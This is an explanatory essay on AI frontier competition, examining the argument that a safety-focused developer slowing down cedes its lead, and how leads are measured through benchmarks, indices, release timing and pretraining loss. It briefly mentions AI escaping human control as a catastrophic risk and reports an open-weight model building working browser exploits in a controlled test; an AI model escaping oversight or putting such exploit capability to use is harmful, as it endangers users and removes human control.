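# What it means to lead the AI frontier, and what a developer loses by slowing down

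## The claim that slowing a careful developer hands the frontier to rivals

The AI frontier is the most advanced AI that exists at a given time. A few companies develop it, chiefly Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot some months behind. Which company leads depends on the measure. One may have the best scores on public tests while another has a stronger model it hasn't released, and either may have the largest revenue. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer on a stated measure, in points or months.

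Some of these companies warn that AI could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Anthropic is the usual example of a safety-focused developer, one that gives reducing such risks as a main reason it exists. Critics ask why such a company does not slow down by deliberately delaying or reducing activities such as training or release. The standard reply is that less careful rivals would take the frontier and everyone would be worse off. A similar argument applies to countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China.

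### How Anthropic and its chief executive put it

This argument entered company policy in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing in the introduction that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does, so restraint by one may not reduce it. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would no longer be able to study safety or work for the public benefit. It said this situation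 had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The passage is almost unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

An Anthropic executive told TIME magazine that the company saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

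In June 2026 Marina Favaro, who heads Anthropic's research institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder, wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They thought the world would probably benefit from more time to deal with the technology, but warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the "least cautious actors" catch up. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one lab alone would change the front-runner and accomplish little else. The day before, OpenAI had argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination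 to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI's argument is about who has the right to decide, and does not depend on whether a lone pause would help a rival.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training and technical progress continued. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", a phrase that covers both a company's lead and a country's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still rejected stopping or pausing, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei also writes there that Anthropic has at many points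 given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, so by his own account a careful developer can choose well and still lose some of its lead.

### The four steps

Written out, the claim runs as follows:

1. Developer A slows activity X.
2. A loses lead L.
3. Rival R gains L.
4. The world is worse off, because R is less careful than A.

Proponents of the claim seldom specify its terms. The February policy refers to "development", which could mean anything from a training run to a product launch. Its rivals are the developers with the weakest protections, who would gain the power to set the pace. An appendix commits Anthropic to certain delays only while the company believes it has a "significant lead", but doesn't say how that lead is measured. In June the rivals were the "least cautious actors" and the lead was technological. A commenter on the LessWrong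 post *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost* replied, "Which less cautious actors, Anthropic?" In Amodei's essays the rivals are mostly authoritarian states.

A developer can slow down without losing its lead. Suppose developer A's best model is six months ahead of its rival R's, and both companies improve at the same steady rate. If A halts for two months, it is still four months ahead. Working at half speed for four months would also shrink its lead by two months. In general, if A works at a fraction *f* of its normal speed for *t* months, its lead shrinks by (1 − *f*) × *t* months, and R passes A only if that is more than A's original lead.

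The length of A's delay can understate or overstate how much of its lead A loses. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's models already speed up the development of their successors. If the same is true at R, R's progress compounds while A stands still, and A loses more of its lead than it would if R moved at a steady pace. But R may also depend on A. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, attributes Chinese models' closeness to the frontier partly to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. If R copies A's models this way, a later release by A leaves R with less to copy, and R slows too. Amodei concedes more generally that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

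A's slowing down may also do harm before R takes the lead, simply by narrowing the gap. Anthropic argues in the same paper that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release products faster, without prudent safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. The February policy also mentions losing the "ability to do safety research", but that need not follow from losing the lead. Safety researchers need strong models to study and money to pay for the work, and a developer in second place could have both.

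The last step also requires R to be less careful than A, which depends on who is in second place. Semafor reported that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced worries much like Anthropic's about slowing alone. If DeepMind took the lead because Anthropic paused, the new leader would have worries similar to the old one's. The argument would then hold only if DeepMind's safeguards are weaker, or if a truly careless developer is close behind both.

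### The stages of making a model

A company can slow one stage of its work while the others go on, so "slowing down" covers several quite different acts.

A developer first pretrains a model by having it predict a vast amount of text, one fragment at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct fragments a little more likely. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that the developer held out of training. Large pretraining runs use many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

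In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and software, another model or a person scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Much of a model's skill as an agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself, comes from this stage.

The developer can then use the model inside the company (internal deployment), often before anyone outside has access. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model that selected partners received in April. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as with no AI at all. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and such self-estimates tend to run high. Still, by May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, so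 internal use is now a large part of how it develops the next model.

Release is the last stage, and it can be limited or broad. A developer can give a few partners access, sell access to the public, or publish the weights so that anyone can run and alter the model.

These stages overlap, since a company usually trains one model while it sells another. It can slow down by holding a finished model back from customers for two months while its own researchers use it every day, or by selling an existing model while training nothing new. These two slowdowns put different leads at risk.

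### Five kinds of lead

| Kind of lead | What one counts | Who can see it | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores on standard tests, or a capability index that combines many of them | Anyone, once a model is public | Overnight, with a new release |
| Unreleased models | The ability of the strongest model a developer has, released or not | The developer, and any partners or evaluators it admits | With each training run, though outsiders learn of it late |
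| Agents | The length and difficulty of tasks that a model finishes by itself | Outside testers for public models; only the developer for its internal work | Over a few months |
| Deployment and revenue | Users, customers and run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) | The developer and its investors; the public through filings and surveys | From quarter to quarter |
| Compute | The chips and data-centre capacity that a developer can use | Partly public, through company reports and outside estimates | Over quarters and years, at the speed of construction |

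Writers switch between these senses of leading without saying so. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and his evidence was commercial: preparations for a stock-market listing, a claimed potential market of $30 trillion and two profitable quarters in a row. A reader of the June statement would have been thinking of technical capability. Favaro and Clark themselves point out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. A developer could therefore look slow from outside while its lead in unreleased systems was growing.

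The two-month delay in release may lose the developer first place on the public tests and some of its customers. Its unreleased lead need not shrink, and might even grow, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead. If the danger lies in who has the most capable AI in-house, the delay hands rivals very little, but a rival may gain a lasting advantage if the lost sales would have paid for the developer's next data centre.

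Now suppose the developer stops pretraining for a year but keeps selling its existing models. Revenue might hold up for some months, so commercial measures would show no change. Meanwhile, rivals train stronger models, and later they pull ahead on benchmarks and win customers. The claim is much more plausible in this case, at least the part about rivals taking the lead.

Coordination also changes the result, because a slowdown that every developer joins roughly preserves their ranking, including any commercial leads. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days before the June statement, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a public offering at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is not evidence about motive, but the filing does show that the company had a commercial lead to protect as well as a technical one.

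### Which lead democracies are supposed to keep

The same ambiguity appears one level up, between countries. In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and divides the competition with China into four fronts:

- intelligence, or which countries develop the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or which countries put AI to best use in their own businesses and public services
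- global distribution, or whose chips and models the world economy runs on
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable through the economic change

Anthropic wants governments to protect America's lead in intelligence, adoption and distribution. It considers intelligence the most important, but acknowledges that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. All three depend on compute. The size of the American lead varies widely with the measure. Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead, while one analysis it cites puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at 4% of that of the American chipmaker Nvidia.

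Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Anthropic as running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practice, and observes that a company can run the safety race while in second place in the race to superintelligence.

Anthropic also objects in *2028* to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Amodei's phrase about authoritarian states building AI "first" seems to imply one. He may mean first to build "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to do whatever a person can do through a computer. Being first to build such a model is different from being 12 months ahead in 2028, and a country that slowed down could lose one lead and keep the other.

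If Anthropic paused and OpenAI did not, Anthropic could lose its place while the American lead over China stayed about the same. The China version of the claim therefore applies mainly to a slowdown across the American industry, where the dispute is over how much time is needed and whether the American lead is long enough to provide it. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the work needs many years, far more than the American lead, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than the American lead, which Anthropic estimated in May at several months. It is closer to the lead of 12 to 24 months that *2028* describes as attainable if the United States tightens its export controls on chips and curbs distillation.

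## Leading on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Each covers a narrow range of skills, and within a year or two of its launch the best models often get nearly everything right. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to combine many benchmarks, and the ranking depends on how they combine them. Two well-known combinations are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In early September 2026, OpenAI led on the ECI and Anthropic led on the Intelligence Index.

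### How many scores become one ranking

The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Few models have taken all of them, and to compare two models that took different tests one has to know how hard each test is. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on one scale, and predict each score from the difference:

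score = σ(α × (C − D))

- *score* is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right, from 0 to 1.
- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals *D* should score 50%.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores climb as capability passes *D*. It is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard.
- *σ* is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

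Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their software starts every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Only differences between *C* and *D* affect the predictions, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum. Because the software fits everything together, a new result for one model can slightly shift the index scores of others.

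Two real scores show how the equation works. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini an ECI of about 142. The model got 78% on a mock school mathematics contest and 19% on an early set of FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. Suppose that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.15 per ECI point (the real fit estimates each slope separately). Difficulties of 134 for the contest and 152 for FrontierMath then come close to both results:

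- contest: 0.15 × (142 − 134) = 1.2, and σ(1.2) = 77%
- FrontierMath: 0.15 × (142 − 152) = −1.5, and σ(−1.5) = 18%

With the same numbers, a model at 150 should get about 92% on the contest and 43% on FrontierMath. Models at 166 and 174 should get 99.2% and 99.8% on the contest, which is too close to tell them apart, but 89% and 96% on FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification. It predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks used to test many models, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. Relative strengths also varied by subject among the models at the top of the index in September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol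 at 162. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering alone was below Fable 5.1's 167.

Google DeepMind, which competes for the top place, funded the Rosetta Stone paper and employs two of its five authors, though Epoch AI runs the index independently. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has built a private version of the index for its own models, whose scores can't be compared with the public ones.

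Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It runs nine tests and averages the results across four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, a French model with category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average to 26.0. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and their weights itself, whereas Epoch estimates each benchmark's weight with a statistical fit. Artificial Analysis also replaces tests as models master them, so scores from different versions of the index are hardly comparable.

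Revisions to the index have already caused confusion. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that comparisons published in early September showed Anthropic leading OpenAI by 66 to 61, but used an outdated version of the index. Both models scored 53 on the current version, so a change of tests had eliminated a five-point lead within days. Smaller revisions also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI model that grades some of the answers, which moved most scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7.

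### Who ranked first in the autumn of 2026

First place on the Intelligence Index changed hands at least three times between early September and mid-November.

| Date | Model in first place | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | The public |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | The public |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | Selected users |
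| By mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | The public |

On September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI. By the end of the month, after Google released Gemini 4 Argon, the firm counted Google among the top three. Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon, which most people could not use, took first place with a score nine points above Argon's, as the firm reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

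Carbon held first place for about two weeks. Fable 5.2 then replaced it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place. On November 18 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored slightly above Carbon and ranked third.

OpenAI's lead on the ECI also ended in November, when Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly the same.

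A third measure, GDPx, reversed the order. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched this benchmark on November 1, with 206 tasks from fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Carbon came fifth with 10.9%, just ahead of Neon with 10.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on all three measures in late November, but which company was first depended on the measure.

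### Turning points into months

People usually state a lead in months ("six months ahead of China"), but an index measures it in points. Analysts can convert points to months by dividing the gap by the leader's rate of gain, or by checking how long ago the leader first reached its rival's current score.

In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with a score of 166, and Fable 5.1 had 164. OpenAI had gone from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with Astra on September 3, 2026, a gain of 16 points in 13 months, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a two-point lead equals a little over a month and a half of progress. But OpenAI's previous best model had scored only 162, so OpenAI did not reach 164 until it released Astra, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Measured by release dates, OpenAI therefore had no lead when it took first place.

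In November Fable 5.2 had an ECI score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra had 166. Anthropic had gained ten points in the ten weeks or so since Fable 5.1. At that rate, more than four points a month, the eight-point gap represents a little under two months. The frontier has moved more slowly over a longer period. Ho and colleagues measured a gain of 0.69 units a year on their original scale after the spring of 2024, or about 16 ECI points, and at that pace eight points represent six months. But Fable 5.1 fell short of 166, so Anthropic must have passed that score after September 1, which puts an upper limit of ten weeks on its lead when Epoch announced the new record. By November 17 GPT-6.2 Astra had closed most of the gap.

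So the same eight points can mean a lead of six months, two months or "at most ten weeks", mainly because companies improve in jumps, at each release. A lead measured by dates grows by a day every day that a rival releases nothing, and can disappear overnight when the rival releases a new model. Dividing the gap in points by a rate of improvement smooths the jumps, but the answer depends on the period used to calculate the rate.

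Division also assumes that a point represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on the ECI come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase as the step from 85 to 100. The method of dates avoids most of this objection because it only requires knowing which of two scores is higher, so it seems better for measuring how far behind a rival is today. Forecasting how much of its lead a developer would lose by pausing still requires a rate, and a range of two to six months fairly reflects how uncertain a forecast based on the index is.

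Neither calculation is very useful when the gaps are small. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months at the average pace of 0.55 units a year. They concluded that several developers were probably only a few months apart.

### Cost, effort and wrong guesses

Rankings usually feature each developer's best model at its most expensive setting. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and more effort generally costs more. Le Recul judged the maximum setting, which everybody tests, to be the worst value from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks.

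Price makes the models even harder to rank. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Le Recul found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same price per token, but the same task cost twice as much on one as on the other. A model that uses fewer tokens does the work for less, and Artificial Analysis found Astra more economical with tokens than almost every other model near the top. But there may be no general answer to which of the two is cheaper. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two published comparisons that contradict each other, and attributes the contradiction to differences in prompts, effort settings, the reuse of stored text and the software around the model.

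More companies qualify as leaders when models are compared on score relative to cost. In September, four companies had models that no rival outscored at the same or a lower cost: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.AI. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Gemini 4 Neon, third overall, did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at half the cost. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models offered the best value at nearly every price, with one DeepSeek model offering the best value at the cheapest end.

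Rankings also depend on how heavily an index penalises wrong answers. One of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience, consists of 3,000 factual questions. Accuracy on it makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on the "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share on which it guesses instead of admitting that it does not know. GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of those questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, guessed on 11%. With a weight of 5%, that difference gives Google's model a 2.4-point advantage, enough to reorder models that are close together. An index that counted only correct answers would not reflect this difference and would favour a model that always guesses.

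### How far Chinese open-weight models trail

Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. Test results since then are consistent with that estimate but do not show the exact size of the lead.

In August the best Chinese models had similar scores on the Intelligence Index. Willison, a software developer who follows new releases, noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below the leading models from DeepSeek and Z.AI. Qwen has only 27 billion weights, while DeepSeek's model has 1.7 trillion. Two weeks later Fable 5.1 scored 66, apparently on the same version of the index, 13 points above the best of these Chinese models.

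GDPx scores give a rough estimate of how many months some developers lag behind. When the benchmark launched on November 1, the top score was 12%, from Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released by September 22. In late November, the best model from any developer other than Anthropic and OpenAI was Gemini 4 Carbon, with 10.9%. Every Chinese model on the list, including new releases from Alibaba and Moonshot, was therefore still below a score that Anthropic had been able to reach two months earlier. The lag on these tasks was at least two months, and could be much longer.

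Benchmarks in general may understate the gap, according to Epoch AI, because there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the tests.

Yet a model can be months behind and still be dangerous. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, attack six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test. It identified the flaws from published fixes that had not yet reached users, and built working attacks for about $1,000 per version. If the worry is what the least careful developer's model can do, whether that model can do serious harm matters more than how far it is behind the leader.

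### Saturation and tuning to the tests

When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that collection, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, although it was meant to stay difficult for longer. Once several models score that close to 100%, the small differences between them may reflect mistakes in the questions as much as ability. GPQA Diamond, a science test, also became saturated, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its Intelligence Index on September 4. Kan and colleagues already call Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, but it still makes up 10% of the current index.

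New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly every model fails a benchmark, the scores sit on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

Developers can also train for the tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a pupil to pass a college entrance exam. Artificial Analysis tries to prevent it by keeping some tasks or answers private, and in September it doubled the weight of the private material to 40% of its index. Epoch's index includes some scores that developers report themselves and may have cherry-picked. Epoch reduces their influence by adding its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards. Neither precaution helps much against a subtler form of tuning, in which a company favors benchmark-like tasks in training because they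 are easy to grade, and neglects work that is harder to grade.

Hong and colleagues tried to measure what this leaves out. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to find the relevant background and choose their own tools, as an employee would. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, which matches their near-tie on the ECI.

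In November, ECI scores no longer matched results on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although their ECI scores were about level. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

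If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's best model gained several points on the ECI in two months but did not improve on Epoch's tasks. Tuning to benchmarks would produce that pattern, but other explanations are possible. Epoch is a single research organisation, people graded the work by hand, and its tasks may happen to suit Claude. Kan and colleagues, who used tasks from 14 outside suppliers, found GPT-6.2 Astra ahead. Epoch's study does show that two models can tie on the ECI and still differ greatly in how useful they are to a particular employer.

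### What first place is worth

A buyer with a very hard problem can reasonably use the top score to decide which model to try first, but the score matters less for ordinary work. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks but not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and he still prefers Opus for editing. Opus also still scored slightly higher than the newer Fable on two tests in which a judge compares finished pieces of work.

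A company's safety measures can also lower its benchmark scores, even when they don't slow anything down. Anthropic and OpenAI run safety classifiers, software that blocks requests in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues say this lowers the GDPx scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and they publish a second table without the affected fields. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, probably because its competitors refused more often. They consider either table defensible, because refusals make a model less useful in those fields but are weak evidence of how intelligent it is.

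A developer can easily lose first place by delaying its releases. Suppose Anthropic had released every model of that autumn two months late, while its rivals kept to their dates. Opus 5.5, which ranked first when it was released on September 22, would have come out on November 22. It would have been the best public Claude model but ranked fourth, behind GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's researchers, meanwhile, could have been using Fable 5.2 since early November.

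## Leading with unreleased models

The best public model is rarely the best model that exists. A developer tests a model and adds safeguards before selling it, and by the time customers have access, the developer has often trained a stronger one. In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models stronger than their public ones. Until that November, outsiders could mostly only guess how strong those models were.

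### Unreleased models and internal deployment

An unreleased model is a trained model that only its developer, or the developer and a few partners, can use. Much of the literature defines internal deployment in nearly the same way, as access for the developer's own organisation only. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company while customers use them too. Its definition covers any model that a company uses for AI research, for generating training data or for maintaining the systems on which it develops and runs its models.

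Under that definition, a model sold to the public can also be internally deployed, while a model that a company has trained and shelved is unreleased but not internally deployed. The definition suits safety questions, because a model with access to the training code could do as much damage there whether it is public or secret. Outside access matters more for a developer's lead, because rivals can test a public model, pay to use it and try to copy it by distillation, but can't do any of this with a model the developer keeps to itself.

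### Two companies publish their figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist charted the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward, including one it had not released (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the chart gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

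Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. One gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". One does this for every token in the text, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

- *N* is the number of tokens in the held-out text.
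- *p₁* is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, *p₂* to the correct second token, and so on.

A token the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 90% adds 0.11. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it rises and falls with the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a loss of 0.904, equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, or 47%, and the unreleased model reached 0.732, or 48%.

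Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in kind. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve, together with scores on the company's private version of the ECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the figures from both companies' charts:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss on the developer's own code | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
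|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August in the chart; released September 1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released September 22 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Released November 9 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in November | 0.761 | 176.4 |
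| OpenAI, unreleased | November | 0.732 | Not published |

In his caption, Kaplan identifies the model with the lowest loss as the strongest Anthropic has deployed internally. That model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a bigger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### How many months the public model trails

The simplest estimate uses dates. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but its unreleased September model, at 181.8, was already stronger. By December 4, when Kaplan published, Anthropic had therefore been ahead of its own best public model for between nine and thirteen weeks. The estimate is a range because the chart dates the unreleased models only by month.

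Dividing the gap by a rate of progress gives much the same answer. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, uses a trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, which makes the 6.9-point gap equal to just under three months of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster, by 10.5 points from August to November, and at that rate the gap would be about two months. Its Fable models improved more slowly, and at their rate the gap is a little over three months. Two to three months is a fair estimate for early December.

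The gap widens and narrows with the release cycle. On the day Fable 5.2 came out, it trailed the September model by only 2.4 points. In an earlier chart of the same index, dprkay found two unreleased models that scored less than two points above public models of the same date, a lead of about three weeks of progress. dprkay thought the two models in each pair were versions of the same pretrained model.

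Something similar may explain the August model. Its loss, 0.238, is almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which came out about three months later and scored 3.6 points higher on the index. Fable 5.2 could be the same pretrained model after more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but if so, the company spent much of the time between the internal model and the public one on further training, rather than simply holding back a finished product.

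### Why nobody can rank the two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their models on their own code, and some code is more predictable than other code, so Anthropic's much lower loss doesn't necessarily mean its models are better at prediction. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 80%, against 48% for OpenAI's best model.

The companies also cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which alone lowers the loss per token. Suppose a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%. If the word is a single token, its loss is 0.69. If the software splits it into "choco" and "late", and "late" is certain to follow "choco", the average loss over the two tokens is 0.35, although the model predicts the word equally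 well.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Kaplan holds that one can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. Even comparing slopes requires care, because a way of splitting text into tokens that halves the loss also halves the rate at which it falls. It's safer to compare the points at which the curves became steeper.

Anthropic's index puts both companies' models on one scale, which makes them easier to rank, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public configuration. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on this index, while the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's public one. The difference in configuration could explain the discrepancy, and so could private tests that happen to suit Claude.

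Most importantly, nobody has published an index score for OpenAI's unreleased model. It would have to score about ten points more than GPT-6.2 Astra to match Anthropic's unreleased model. That would be a large but not implausible step, as OpenAI's best public model gained about eight points on Epoch's index between September and November. Google DeepMind is missing from the comparison. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called on Anthropic and Google to follow OpenAI's example, and Anthropic did within days.

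### What loss leaves out

Developers measure loss on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning, so it cannot register anything that the later stage adds. OpenAI's older models show how much that can be:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have practically the same loss, but o3, which OpenAI trained heavily by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. A rule that stopped developers at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

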